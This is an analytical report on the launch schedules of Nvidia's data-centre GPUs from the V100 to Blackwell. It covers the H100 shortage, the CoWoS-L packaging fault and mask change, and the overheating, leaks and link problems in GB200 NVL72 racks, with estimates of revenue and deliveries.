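Nvidia's data-centre launches after Fermi look different. It announced the V100 in May 2017, promising its own systems for the third quarter and other makers' servers for the fourth. Amazon was renting out V100s by the end of October. The V100 was a very large chip, at about 8 square centimetres, and had a new kind of circuit for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. But TSMC made it on a refined version of the process used for its predecessor, the P100, which had already used CoWoS packaging and HBM.

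Nvidia announced the A100 in May 2020 and said it was already in full production and shipping. Epoch AI dates the first shipments to June, so the slip was a few weeks at most. The A100 moved Nvidia's data-centre line to TSMC's 7-nanometre process, which TSMC had been using to make other companies' chips for about two years. The full design has 128 processing blocks, but the A100 specification required only 108, which left plenty of room for defects. Nvidia built its own DGX A100 server with AMD processors that had been on sale since the previous summer.

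The A100 was on time partly because Nvidia announced it once production was under way, which left almost no time for a delay. The launch is therefore good evidence that Nvidia could launch a large chip without trouble, but weak evidence about how reliable its dates are a year ahead.

### The H100 and the processor beside it

Nvidia took more risk with the dates for the H100. When it announced the accelerator in March 2022, it promised both the H100 and its own eight-accelerator server, the DGX H100, for the third quarter of that year. On 20 September it announced that the H100 was in full production and that other makers would ship their first H100 servers in October. The H100 would miss its third-quarter date, as Smith (2022) noted in *NVIDIA*, but by about a month at most.

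By January 2023, the H100 was bringing in much more revenue than the A100, according to Epoch AI, which cites Nvidia's comments to investors. Since the A100 had dominated sales until late 2022, the H100 must have passed a tenth of Nvidia's accelerator revenue within about three months of its first shipment.

The DGX H100 took longer. In September 2022 Nvidia postponed it to the first quarter of 2023. In March 2023 the company announced that the servers were in full production and "coming soon". NVIDIA's *Now Shipping* reported them shipping at the start of May, seven months after the end of the originally promised quarter.

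The most likely reason for most of this delay is the server's main processor. Nvidia had designed the DGX H100 around two Sapphire Rapids chips, the same processors that Aurora was waiting for, and Intel didn't launch them until 10 January 2023. Other makers could ship H100s in October, presumably because they could pair them with processors already on sale. But nearly four of the seven months came after Intel's launch, so the processor may not explain the whole delay. Early supplies of Sapphire Rapids may have been short, or Nvidia may have needed the time to finish its own system.

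The DGX H100 delay probably had a modest effect on the total supply of computing. Epoch AI cites an estimate that complete servers made up about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023, and Nvidia could sell the accelerators to other server makers in the meantime. The launch was about a month late for a forecaster counting accelerators, but seven months late for one counting Nvidia's complete systems.

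Cloud customers also had to wait for the H100. In March 2023, five months after the first shipments, NVIDIA said Microsoft's H100 service was in private preview and Amazon's was still to come. Meta, however, had already deployed H100s for its own researchers.

### Why the H100 was scarce in 2023

For most of 2023 buyers couldn't get as many H100s as they wanted, and it would be easy to remember this as a ramp that went wrong. There are two different comparisons here:

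delay: units shipped < units planned for that date

scarcity: units shipped < units customers want at the going price

A new chip can be in short supply because yields are below plan, because demand is above plan, or both. Both contributed to the 40-nanometre shortage of 2009. In 2023 production was growing very fast, but demand had grown faster after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the following year. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of sales in 2023 and 2024 to the H100 and its close successor, the H200, and puts the average price in 2023 at around $31,000. These figures imply that Nvidia sold roughly a million H100s in the accelerator's first full year, which suggests the ramp did not fail.

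In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company was short of CoWoS packaging capacity, not AI chips (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC*). Every H100 needs this packaging, and TSMC had sized its packaging lines before demand surged. *TSMC Prediction* (T0@st, 2023) quotes Liu as saying that TSMC was trying to meet about 80% of customers' needs. The real shortage may have been smaller than that figure implies, since buyers who expect to receive only part of an order tend to ask for more than they need.

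Liu expected the shortage to last about 18 months, until early 2025. This was a good forecast, since CoWoS capacity was still almost fully used then and the constraint eased later that year.

Long waiting lists are therefore poor evidence that a launch has slipped. In mid-2023, a forecaster would have been wrong to lower an estimate of Nvidia's output because of them, and also wrong to assume that output would rise to match orders. The rate at which TSMC was adding packaging lines was a better guide.

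### What was new besides the chip

| Product | First public date | What happened | Slip | New besides the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi gaming cards | Q1 2010 | Launched March 2010 | None | 40 nm process |
| Fermi C2070 | Q2 2010 | Moved to Q3 2010 | Up to 3 months | 40 nm process |
| Knights Hill | 2016 | Cancelled November 2017 | Never arrived | Intel's 10 nm process |
| Aurora with Ponte Vecchio | 2021 | Fully delivered June 2023 | 18 months | Intel's 7 nm process, 47-die package, Sapphire Rapids |
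| V100 in other makers' servers and clouds | Q4 2017 | Available October 2017 | None | Little |
| A100 | May 2020 | Shipped by June 2020 | A few weeks at most | Process already two years old |
| H100 | Q3 2022 | Shipped October 2022 | Up to a month | Process already two years old |
| DGX H100 | Q3 2022 | Shipping by May 2023 | 7 months | Sapphire Rapids |

All of these were new designs, but the troubled ones also depended on a new manufacturing process, a new package or another company's new processor. The V100, A100 and H100 were made with processes and packaging that TSMC had already used for other chips. When several things are new at once, any one of them can be late, and faults are harder to trace.

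This pattern rests on too few cases to measure an effect, and it has an exception. AMD's Cypress, the GPU that beat Fermi to market by six months, was a new chip on the same troubled 40-nanometre process. *The RV870 Story* (Shimpi, 2010) attributes its launch to practice on a smaller chip, the RV740, which AMD released in April 2009. AMD's engineers had worried that the tiny vertical connections between wiring layers would fail, so they put in two wherever the design called for one. They then found that transistor dimensions varied far more than TSMC had led them to expect, which made some chips slow and others leak current. Fixing this took so long that AMD mostly lost the RV740 as a product, but it could apply the lessons to Cypress. Nvidia's first 40-nanometre chips were smaller than the RV740, and it had none as large until November 2009. Shimpi admits that the Nvidia half of this comparison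 rests on rumour. For months after the launch, AMD still couldn't get enough working Cypress chips from TSMC to meet demand.

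## 2024: the packaging fault in Nvidia's Blackwell

Blackwell, the generation after the H100, kept much of what had made the H100's launch go smoothly. TSMC made its dies on a refined version of the same 4-nanometre process. But the package was new and joined two very large dies using CoWoS-L, which TSMC had never used for a high-volume product. By the summer of 2024 Nvidia had found that too few of the finished GPUs worked, and it had to change the chip's masks shortly before it planned to sell the GPUs in quantity.

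### From "later this year" to December

NVIDIA (2024) announced Blackwell on 18 March and promised that products would be available from its partners starting later that year. On an earnings call on 22 May, Huang said that production shipments would start in Nvidia's second fiscal quarter and ramp in the third, and that customers should have data centres running in the fourth. Those quarters ended in July 2024, October 2024 and January 2025.

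On 2 August the news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay the chips by three months or more, with no big shipments expected before the first quarter of 2025. It cited two unnamed people who helped produce the chip and its servers, and reported that Nvidia had told Microsoft about the delay that week. Nvidia replied that production was "on track to ramp" later in the year (Wong, 2024, *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*). The reply was consistent with the March promise but vaguer than Huang's statement in May.

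Nvidia confirmed part of the story with its results on 28 August. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2024) reported that the company had changed the GPU's mask to improve yield. It also said that the production ramp would begin in the quarter to January 2025 and bring in several billion dollars that quarter. Huang told analysts, "There were no functional changes necessary," according to Oreskovic's *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall* (2024). Huang also said that production would start in the fourth quarter, and later explained on the same call that he meant shipping finished products, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

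In October The Information reported friction between Nvidia and TSMC over the fault. Huang called such reports "fake news" and took the blame at an event in Copenhagen on 23 October. He said Blackwell had worked but a design flaw had kept the yield low, and that this was "100% Nvidia's fault", according to Hsiao in *Nvidia takes full Blackwell delay accountability, seeks to dispel tension with TSMC*. He also said a Blackwell computer needed seven new chips, which all had to go into production at the same time.

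By 20 November Blackwell was in "full production". Nvidia had shipped 13,000 sample GPUs in the quarter to October but no production systems, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs* dates Blackwell's release to early December. Blackwell had brought in $11 billion by the end of the following quarter, on 26 January 2025.

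### Why Nvidia joined two dies

The H100's die, with 80 billion transistors, was already close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. Blackwell's manufacturing process was only a refinement of the H100's, so it could not fit many more transistors into the same area. To reach 208 billion, Nvidia put two full-size dies side by side and connected them with a link that carries 10 terabytes a second, so that software can treat the pair as a single GPU.

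A package this large was close to the limit of CoWoS-S, in which the wiring layer, or interposer, is a single piece of silicon. For AMD's MI300 accelerator, TSMC had made an interposer about 3.5 times the area of a single lithographic exposure. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), calls this the practical limit. Silicon is brittle, so a large, very thin slab is hard to handle. TSMC also has to stitch several exposures together to make an interposer this large, which raises the cost. Blackwell's two compute dies alone take up almost two exposures' worth of area, the eight stacks of memory take up more, and Nvidia's later designs would need still more room.

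The organic layer in CoWoS-L is less brittle than silicon but can't carry wires as densely. TSMC therefore embeds silicon bridges wherever two neighbouring dies need a fast connection. Each bridge lies under the edges of both dies, and its fine wires carry signals from one to the other. Packages made this way can reach six times the area of a single exposure, according to 3D InCites' *Nvidia’s Blackwell Experiences Delays*.

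TSMC has to place the bridges precisely because the tiny solder bumps on each die must line up with the contacts on the bridge. The bridges between the two compute dies are the most critical because they carry the 10-terabyte link.

### How unequal expansion bends a package

Materials expand when they warm up and shrink when they cool, some much more than others. The change in length is

ΔL = α × L × ΔT

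where L is the length, ΔT is the change in temperature and α is the material's coefficient of thermal expansion. For silicon α is about 3 millionths per degree, while for the substrate under the package it may be around 15 millionths. As an illustration, take a package 50 millimetres across that cools by 200 degrees after soldering. The silicon would shrink by 0.03 millimetres and the substrate by 0.15. The difference of 0.12 millimetres is several times the spacing of the smallest bumps in such a package.

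Solder and glue hold the layers together, so they can't slide past each other. The package bends instead, like the metal strip in an old thermostat, and some bumps may crack or fail to make contact. The same forces return whenever the chip heats and cools in use, so a connection that survives assembly can still fail later.

In CoWoS-S, the dies and the interposer are both silicon and shrink together, so most of the mismatch is between the interposer and the substrate. CoWoS-L adds a mismatch inside the interposer, because the organic material shrinks more than the embedded silicon bridges. This can make the bending uneven, and even slight bending matters at the bridges because their bumps are so fine. Patel and colleagues list this warping as one of Blackwell's problems.

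### What Nvidia confirmed and what others inferred

Nvidia's statements did not mention warping. The company confirmed that yield was low and that it had changed a mask to raise it, without changing what the chip does. When an analyst asked on the August call whether the packaging had changed too, Huang discussed only the mask, according to Equibles. By November, the company had reported that the mask change improved yields, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q3, sees Hopper, Blackwell shipping in Q4*.

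Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis passed on rumours that the bridges needed a redesign, along with the bumps and top few wiring layers of the Blackwell die. The Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times* reported that Nvidia had changed six mask layers to deal with unstable metal layers. Because the fault was in the wiring, Nvidia didn't need a new tape-out. Another Taiwanese newspaper, *Economic Daily News*, suggested that packaging yield was the problem. Both newspaper reports appear in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production*.

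These accounts are broadly compatible, and they fit what Nvidia confirmed. The top wiring layers connect the rest of the die to its bumps. Nvidia would need new masks for those layers to move the bumps or to help the wiring under them withstand more strain, but it could leave the transistors alone. This would also explain why the fix was fairly quick, since a change to the transistors would have required starting wafers from scratch. *Commercial Times* reported that Nvidia had solved the problem by July and would have the corrected B200 by late October, about three months later.

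The 3D InCites article, by the packaging specialist Phil Garrou, largely repeats SemiAnalysis, however, so it isn't independent evidence. *Commercial Times* reported that Nvidia would use CoWoS-S for the rest of 2024 to package the GB200, a module with two B200s and a processor. This is hard to believe because the B200 was designed around bridges.

heise online's *Blackwell* repeated a different rumour, that yield had been below 10% because the transistors were too densely packed. This fits less well, since Nvidia could hardly have fixed overcrowded transistors by changing only the wiring above them.

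According to The Information's October report, which Hsiao summarises, Nvidia's engineers found in tests a few weeks after the chip's release that it did not work properly under data-centre conditions. Some engineers blamed the design and others blamed CoWoS-L. Two TSMC engineers said that Nvidia was in a hurry and allowed much less time for the work than Apple does.

The two explanations are compatible. If the die's bumps and wiring couldn't withstand the strains of a new kind of package, Nvidia's design error would have shown up as poor packaging yield at TSMC. Huang's admission therefore doesn't rule out warping. A mismatch between die and package is probably the best explanation, although Nvidia's public statements aren't enough to confirm it.

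### Too few packaging lines of the right kind

Even with a perfect design, Nvidia could not have had all the Blackwells it wanted in late 2024, because TSMC had too little CoWoS-L capacity. TSMC had spent two years adding CoWoS-S lines, mostly for Nvidia, which was now quickly moving its orders to CoWoS-L. TSMC responded by building a new CoWoS-L factory, AP6, and converting CoWoS-S lines at an existing one, AP3. Without the conversion, the old lines would have stood partly idle and CoWoS-L output would have grown even more slowly, according to Patel and colleagues.

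They expected the conversion to make the ramp "very lumpy". A line produces nothing while workers are converting it, and then its whole capacity becomes available at once. Suppose TSMC has ten lines that each package 10,000 GPUs a month, and converting two of them takes two months. CoWoS-S output immediately falls by 20,000 GPUs a month, and two months later CoWoS-L output jumps by the same amount. A smooth curve drawn between year-end capacity figures would miss both the two-month gap and the jump.

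The switch from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L also made news about orders harder to interpret. In January 2025 the Taiwanese press reported that Nvidia might cut its CoWoS-S orders by as much as 80%, partly because Hopper, the H100's generation, was ending. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Is Expected to Increase Shipments of Blackwell GPUs Featuring CoWoS-L* (2025) reported that Nvidia was shifting 60% of its demand from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L, where capacity was tight, so the cuts alone did not show that overall demand was falling. Huang said that month that Nvidia would move its CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L without reducing the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. Within weeks *Economic Daily News* reported that Nvidia had secured more than 70% of TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity for 2025, according to Nomad76's *TSMC Reserves 70% of 2025 CoWoS-L Capacity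 for NVIDIA*.

### Hopper as a stopgap

Nvidia filled most of the gap by selling more Hopper GPUs. These were already in production and used CoWoS-S, so neither the design fault nor the shortage of CoWoS-L affected them. In August Nvidia forecast that Hopper shipments would rise in the second half of its financial year. Sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, exceeded $10 billion in the quarter to October.

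Nvidia's data-centre revenue therefore kept rising, so a forecaster could not have detected Blackwell's delay from the totals. Revenue was $26.3 billion in the quarter to July and $30.8 billion in the quarter to October, when Blackwell production sales were still zero. In the next quarter it reached $35.6 billion, of which Blackwell contributed $11 billion, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Data-centre revenue from other products fell by about $6 billion, even though H200 sales were still growing, so customers were presumably buying far fewer H100s.

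However, revenue is a poor measure of the computing power delivered. Nvidia reported that Blackwell was 2.2 times as fast as Hopper on an industry benchmark for training. At that ratio, replacing 100,000 missing Blackwells takes 220,000 Hoppers, along with the power and space to run them. The two generations also competed for packaging capacity, since TSMC couldn't convert a CoWoS-S line to CoWoS-L while that line was still packaging Hoppers.

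### Racks first, and a chip that never arrived

Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia gave almost all of its scarce CoWoS-L packages to its rack-scale GB200 systems, including the NVL72. They considered these systems the best value for large cloud companies running the biggest models. The racks also had problems, such as overheating and water leaks, but Patel and colleagues thought most of these were minor and had not caused the shortfall. They also expected Nvidia to "effectively" cancel the B100 and B200 in ordinary eight-GPU servers after small initial volumes. This seems to have been too pessimistic, because Nvidia still listed eight-GPU versions of Blackwell in November.

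According to the same analysis, Nvidia planned a simpler chip, the B200A, for those servers. It would have had one compute die and four memory stacks, so that TSMC could package it with CoWoS-S and other companies, such as Amkor and Samsung, could package it too. Its memory bandwidth of up to 4 terabytes a second would have been lower than that of the H200, which was already on sale. In August 2024 TrendForce also linked the B200A to yield problems with CoWoS-L, and expected server makers to receive it after the first half of 2025.

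Nvidia abandoned the B200A before then. In October, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Renames Blackwell Ultra to B300 Series* (2024) reported that a planned upgrade, the B200A Ultra, was now called the B300A. TechRadar's *Nvidia has renamed its Blackwell Ultra product series*, citing TrendForce, reported that Nvidia had switched from the B200A to the B300A during the design phase. Early in 2025, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Nvidia had discontinued single-die versions of the 200 series, including the B200A, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly prioritizing dual-die Blackwell GPUs with CoWoS-L packaging*. According to TrendForce, *Commercial Times* still expected a single-die GB300A in the second half of 2025, while *Economic Daily News* saw little demand for it.

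The B200A probably came too late to be useful. Nvidia had corrected the main chip by the end of 2024, at least six months before server makers were due to receive the substitute. Hopper worked as a stopgap because TSMC was already making it.

### What low yield cost Nvidia

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 78.4% in the quarter to April 2024 to 75.1% in the quarter to July. Nvidia attributed this mainly to provisions for "low-yielding Blackwell material" and a larger share of new products. On revenue of $30 billion, the 3.3-point fall is about $1 billion. Even if Blackwell provisions accounted for all of it, that would cover the production cost of only about 150,000 B200s, at Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400 each.

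Nvidia didn't have to scrap everything made with the old masks. It planned to ship some of this low-yield material in 2024 to meet demand, according to ITPro's *Jensen Huang just issued a big update on Nvidia's Blackwell chip flaws*. A working GPU from a poor batch still works, but it has to carry the cost of the failures around it. Epoch AI's figures imply that, for a packaging yield Y,

cost per working B200 = $5,400 + $3,800 × (1/Y - 1)

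At a yield of 50%, this comes to $9,200, far below the reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000. At 10%, the highest yield given in the rumour that heise online repeated, it would be about $39,600, and Nvidia would make little or nothing. Customers were waiting, so Nvidia had good reason to sell working chips from the old masks unless the yield was extremely low.

The margin kept falling after the fix, to 74.6% in the quarter to October and 73.0% in the quarter to January, partly because of yield and partly because Nvidia was selling more complex and expensive systems. In November its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, was still talking about improving yields through the following year. She expected margins in the low 70s early in the ramp and thought they could return to the mid-70s in the second half of 2025.

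### How late Blackwell was

Blackwell's slip depends on which promise one starts from.

| Milestone | First public date | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products available from partners | By the end of 2024 (March) | Released in early December 2024 | None |
| Production shipments begin | By late July 2024 (May) | Between November and early December 2024 | 3 to 4 months |
| Shipments ramp up | August to October 2024 (May) | November 2024 to January 2025 | About 3 months |
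| Customers' data centres running | By late January 2025 (May) | Microsoft announced a private preview in November 2024 | Partly met |

Huang didn't define "ramp", so the third row is approximate. But Blackwell supplied 31% of data-centre revenue in its first quarter of production sales, well above the 10% threshold for volume shipment. As for the last row, Microsoft had deployed tens of thousands of Blackwell GPUs by late May 2025 and expected to reach hundreds of thousands, according to FactSet's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), which is a much larger scale than a private preview for selected customers.

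The August report of a delay of three months or more was therefore about right relative to Huang's May timetable, although a forecaster who had only the March announcement would have recorded the launch as on time.

Patel and colleagues judged that the fault would affect volumes more than the date of first shipment. First shipments and the ramp both slipped by about a quarter, but Patel and colleagues were probably right about the number of units, because even a short delay removes a large part of the early total when output is growing quickly. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first quarter and just under $24 billion in the next, according to figures in VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's May 2025 call. If the same ramp had started a quarter earlier, sales by the end of January 2025 would have been about $35 billion instead of $11 billion. The true loss was probably smaller, since TSMC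 had fewer CoWoS-L lines in autumn 2024 and could not have supported the same growth then.

Blackwell production also fell short of the original plan, although it is unclear by how much. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia and TSMC had aimed to reach more than a million chips a quarter, but did not say by when. At $30,000 per GPU, Blackwell revenue of $11 billion would equal about 370,000 GPUs, and $24 billion about 800,000. The actual numbers were lower, because that revenue also includes processors, switches and other rack parts. In February 2025 *Economic Daily News* forecast shipments of just over 2 million for the whole year, or about half a million a quarter. The public figures don't show how much of the shortfall came from the design fault and how much from the shortage of CoWoS-L lines.

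## Late 2024 to 2025: assembling Blackwell racks

The mask change gave Nvidia working Blackwell GPUs by late 2024, but it had designed most of them for its 72-GPU rack, the GB200 NVL72, which didn't yet work reliably. Server makers spent the winter trying to get the rack to pass its tests. Blackwell revenue still rose quickly, so for several months Nvidia sold more computing capacity than customers could put into use.

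### What Nvidia put in the rack

An NVL72 has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays that connect them. Each compute tray has four GPUs and two of Nvidia's Grace processors. Nvidia's previous standard product was a server with eight GPUs. Huang told analysts in May 2025 that each rack contains 1.2 million components and weighs nearly two tons, according to FactSet.

The rack draws about 124 kilowatts, as Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, estimated. A rack of ordinary servers draws up to 12 kilowatts and a rack of air-cooled H100s about 40. Air can't remove heat fast enough at this density, so the NVL72 pumps liquid past the chips instead. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's accelerated computing business, told the trade publication DCD that the coolant enters at 45°C and leaves at 65°C. The flow this requires is

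flow = heat / (specific heat × temperature rise)

If the coolant behaves like water and warms by 20°C, removing 120 kilowatts requires a flow of 120 / (4.2 × 20), or about 1.4 litres a second.

The GPUs exchange data through NVLink, Nvidia's own type of connection. Each GPU can send 7,200 gigabits a second and receive at the same rate. One copper cable carries 200 gigabits a second in one direction, so each GPU needs 36 cables out and 36 in, and the whole rack needs 5,184. Optical links would have needed 648 transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Patel and colleagues calculate that these would have added 19 kilowatts of power use and about $550,000 in parts, and they consider the newest transceivers much less reliable than copper. But copper can carry such fast signals only a short distance, so Nvidia had to pack the GPUs closely together, which made them harder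 to cool.

Many data centres couldn't power or cool a rack like this. In July 2024 Patel and colleagues expected most customers to choose a version split across two racks of about 66 kilowatts each, even though it needed twice as many switch chips. This forecast seems to have been wrong, since Epoch AI later judged that the NVL72 was by far the most popular form of Blackwell.

Large customers also wanted their own changes. Amazon planned to use its own network cards, which don't fit under the standard cooling plate, so it needed a taller tray and new heat simulations. Patel and colleagues expected this to delay Amazon's racks.

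### How each fault stops a rack

A GPU that gets too hot slows down or shuts off to protect itself, so a rack can fail a full-load test even if every chip in it works. Uneven cooling alone can cause such a failure. For example, if a blockage halves the flow through one tray, the coolant there warms by 40 degrees instead of 20 and leaves at 85°C. Overheating can also damage components, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's data center Blackwell GPUs reportedly overheat, requiring rack redesigns* noted. To fix the overheating, Nvidia had its suppliers change the rack's design several times in 2024.

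In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant reaches each tray through connectors, any of which can leak onto the electronics. If each of the 27 trays has one inlet and one outlet, the rack has 54 connections. Even a 1% chance of a leak at each would leave about four racks in ten with at least one leak. Technicians have to shut down a leaking rack to repair it. Suppliers needed several months to deal with overheating and leaks, according to a May 2025 *Financial Times* report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*.

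The copper links can fail less visibly. At 200 gigabits a second, signals in neighbouring wires interfere with each other, and the connectors are more expensive than the cables because they have to prevent this. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a later version of the rack with the same layout, in which each GPU has 18 ports, one for each switch chip. That works out at four cables per port, so one poor contact can slow or break one of a GPU's 18 links. When a program divides its work among all 72 GPUs, the others have to wait for the one with the slow link. A weak contact may also fail only when the rack is hot and busy, so a short test can miss it.

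An engineer at one supplier told the *Financial Times* that internal tests had revealed connection problems, and that the supplier had worked with Nvidia to solve them two or three months earlier. This puts the fix in February or March 2025.

The same report mentioned software bugs, which suppliers attributed to the difficulty of synchronising so many processors. Engineers can fix software without opening the rack, but first they have to work out that it is at fault. A bug can make good hardware fail a test or hide a bad part. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a later account of training a large AI model, describes a bug in NCCL, the library that Nvidia GPUs use to communicate. The bug kept network card failures from registering as errors, so jobs froze instead of crashing.

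### From the first reports to volume deliveries

On 17 November 2024, The Information's *Nvidia Customers Worry About Snag With New AI Chip Servers* reported the overheating and repeated design changes. Customers worried about when they could use the racks. According to DCD, a smaller rack with 36 GPUs had similar problems. An Nvidia spokesperson called such engineering changes "normal and expected".

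SemiAnalysis, which had judged most of the rack's faults minor in August, thought the concern was overblown. Huang told Reuters that there were "no issues" with the liquid-cooled systems, according to TrendForce. On the 20 November earnings call, he did not address the report directly but said the ramp was in great shape (Fortune, 2024).

Some racks did reach customers that month. Michael Dell announced that his company was delivering NVL72s to CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, but didn't say how many. Kress told investors that all of Nvidia's major partners had Blackwell and were "working to bring up their data centers", according to ABC News' *Nvidia beats earnings expectations as investors eye demand for Blackwell AI chips*.

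In a second report, on 13 January 2025, The Information wrote that the first racks were overheating and had glitches in the connections between chips, and that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders. Each company had ordered at least $10 billion worth of racks. Some planned to wait for a later version or buy older chips instead, according to *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports* (Bajwa, 2025). Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell GPUs at a site in Phoenix, but when the delays appeared, OpenAI, which was going to use them, asked for Hoppers instead.

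The *Financial Times* reported on 27 May that Foxconn, Inventec, Dell and Wistron had solved the problems and were quickly increasing production. Nvidia's Taiwanese partners said they had begun delivering GB200 racks at the end of the first quarter. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Resolves Technical Issues with Blackwell Rack, Ramps Up Shipments* quotes a SemiAnalysis analyst who blamed Nvidia for the delays, saying it had given its partners too little time to prepare.

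Dell's November deliveries don't necessarily contradict this, since a server maker can ship a few racks long before it can build them in quantity. The suppliers' account makes Huang's denial look too strong, because they were still working on overheating and leaks after he made it. But SemiAnalysis may have been right that heat wasn't the main obstacle. In December, *Nvidia's Christmas Present* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) attributed Blackwell's delays to the silicon, the packaging and the backplane (the part of the rack that holds the copper links) and didn't mention cooling.

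According to DCD, many customers were due to receive their racks in the first half of 2025. Deliveries that started in late March could still meet that date, but left little time for further delays. Huang had promised in May 2024 that customers' data centres would be running by January 2025, and volume deliveries of the racks were at least two months late by that measure.

### How revenue rose while racks were stuck

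| Quarter ending | Blackwell revenue | State of the racks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | None from production units | Suppliers still changing the design |
| January 2025 | $11 billion | First deliveries, with reports of cut orders |
| April 2025 | About $24 billion | Taiwanese makers begin deliveries near the end of March |
| July 2025 | About $28 billion | Nearly 1,000 racks a week by late May |

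The April figure follows from Kress's statement that Blackwell supplied nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue, which excludes networking. The July figure is the April figure plus the 17% growth that Nvidia reported for the following quarter.

Nvidia could sell this much because other companies assemble most of its servers, as Epoch AI notes. Nvidia makes the sale when it delivers GPUs or boards to the assembler, so a board waiting in a factory for a working rack already counts as Nvidia revenue.

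Many GPUs may have been waiting for racks. Epoch AI assumes in its GB200 estimates that Nvidia earns $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. At those prices, $11 billion buys between 260,000 and 330,000 GPUs, enough for about 3,600 to 4,600 racks. But Taiwanese suppliers did not begin delivering racks until two months after that quarter ended.

The real gap was smaller, because some Blackwells went into ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis explained in 2024 that Nvidia built the B100's board to fit existing H100 server designs, so customers could use Blackwell without a new kind of rack. Some of the revenue may also have come from networking equipment. But Epoch AI believes most B200s went into GB200 systems, so server makers were probably holding enough GPUs for well over a thousand racks by the end of January.

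Nvidia's accounts are compatible with this but don't prove it. NVIDIA (2025) reported that customers owed it $23.1 billion at the end of January, equal to 53 days of revenue, up from $17.7 billion, or 46 days, three months earlier. Server makers may have been slower to pay while they held unfinished racks. But the number of days also rises if a company ships more of its goods near the end of a quarter, which is likely in a steep ramp. Nvidia's own inventory rose by $2.4 billion in the quarter, to $10.1 billion, but that excludes boards it had already sold.

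The cut orders didn't visibly reduce Nvidia's revenue either. Demand for Blackwell exceeded supply, so Nvidia could offer the racks to other buyers, and customers who switched to Hopper were still buying from Nvidia.

Waiting stock may also explain why deliveries grew so quickly in the spring, because once engineers had found a fix, they could apply it to racks that were already mostly built. On the May call, Kress said that large cloud companies were "each" deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72s a week, which can't be right. At that rate, four companies would install 52,000 racks with 3.7 million GPUs in a quarter, more than the 3 million Blackwell GPUs that Huang said Nvidia had sold outside China through October 2025. The May figure makes sense as a total, and in August Kress gave about 1,000 racks a week as total production, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

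### Getting delivered racks to train models

By June 2025, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Google were all renting out GB200 NVL72s, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia releases MLPerf Training results as it ramps AI factories*. But as of 20 August, nobody had completed a large training run on them, and even the most advanced operators couldn't yet do so, according to Patel and Nishball (2025) in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*. This was nine months after Dell's first deliveries and nearly five months after volume deliveries began. Companies were still training their largest models on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs.

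A week later Nvidia named OpenAI, Meta and Mistral as companies using GB200 racks "at data center scale" to train new models and serve existing ones. Both accounts can be true, since a company can start training on a system long before it finishes a large run. Nvidia had an obvious interest in giving the more favourable account. SemiAnalysis relied partly on complaints from operators, who have less reason to complain when their systems work.

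The copper backplane was the main hardware problem that Patel and Nishball described. It remained unreliable even after an extensive burn-in, in which engineers run a new system hard to expose weak parts. Poor diagnostic tools also made backplane faults slower to trace. Patel and Nishball advised Nvidia to make its partners test racks more strictly before handing them over. The suppliers' fix of February or March had evidently made the links reliable enough to ship but not to sustain a training job that runs for weeks on thousands of GPUs.

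Large training jobs are especially vulnerable because one fault can stop the whole job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU training cluster, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That is one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about one every 29 days for a group of 72 GPUs. Serving a finished model is easier because a company can usually run a copy on a small part of the cluster and send users elsewhere if that part fails. Many racks were therefore probably useful for serving models well before they were reliable enough for large training runs.

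In the 504-GPU cluster, NVLink errors were the most common fault, with five of the 17 cases (29%). The paper compares this with 1.7% in an earlier study. The *Beam Model Technical Report* traces most of its cluster's NVLink faults to the switches, and records that 89 of the 99 failures during one large training job resolved automatically. These figures suggest that the links between GPUs have become one of the main sources of failure, but neither cluster is a sample of early NVL72 racks, so the figures can't show how often those racks failed.

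Blackwell's software also took time to mature, as the H100's had. In tests on 128 H100s, Patel and Nishball found that better software alone raised a training program's use of the chips' peak speed from 34% to 54% during 2024, the H100's second year of mass deployment. Nvidia said in August 2025 that software had more than doubled Blackwell's performance since launch. Early Blackwell customers therefore got less computing from each working GPU than later customers did, besides losing time to faults.

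Patel and Nishball thought the GB200 was ramping only slightly more slowly than earlier generations, and expected large improvements by the end of the year. New architectures normally take a long time to bring up, so faults in the rack did not account for all of the nine months.

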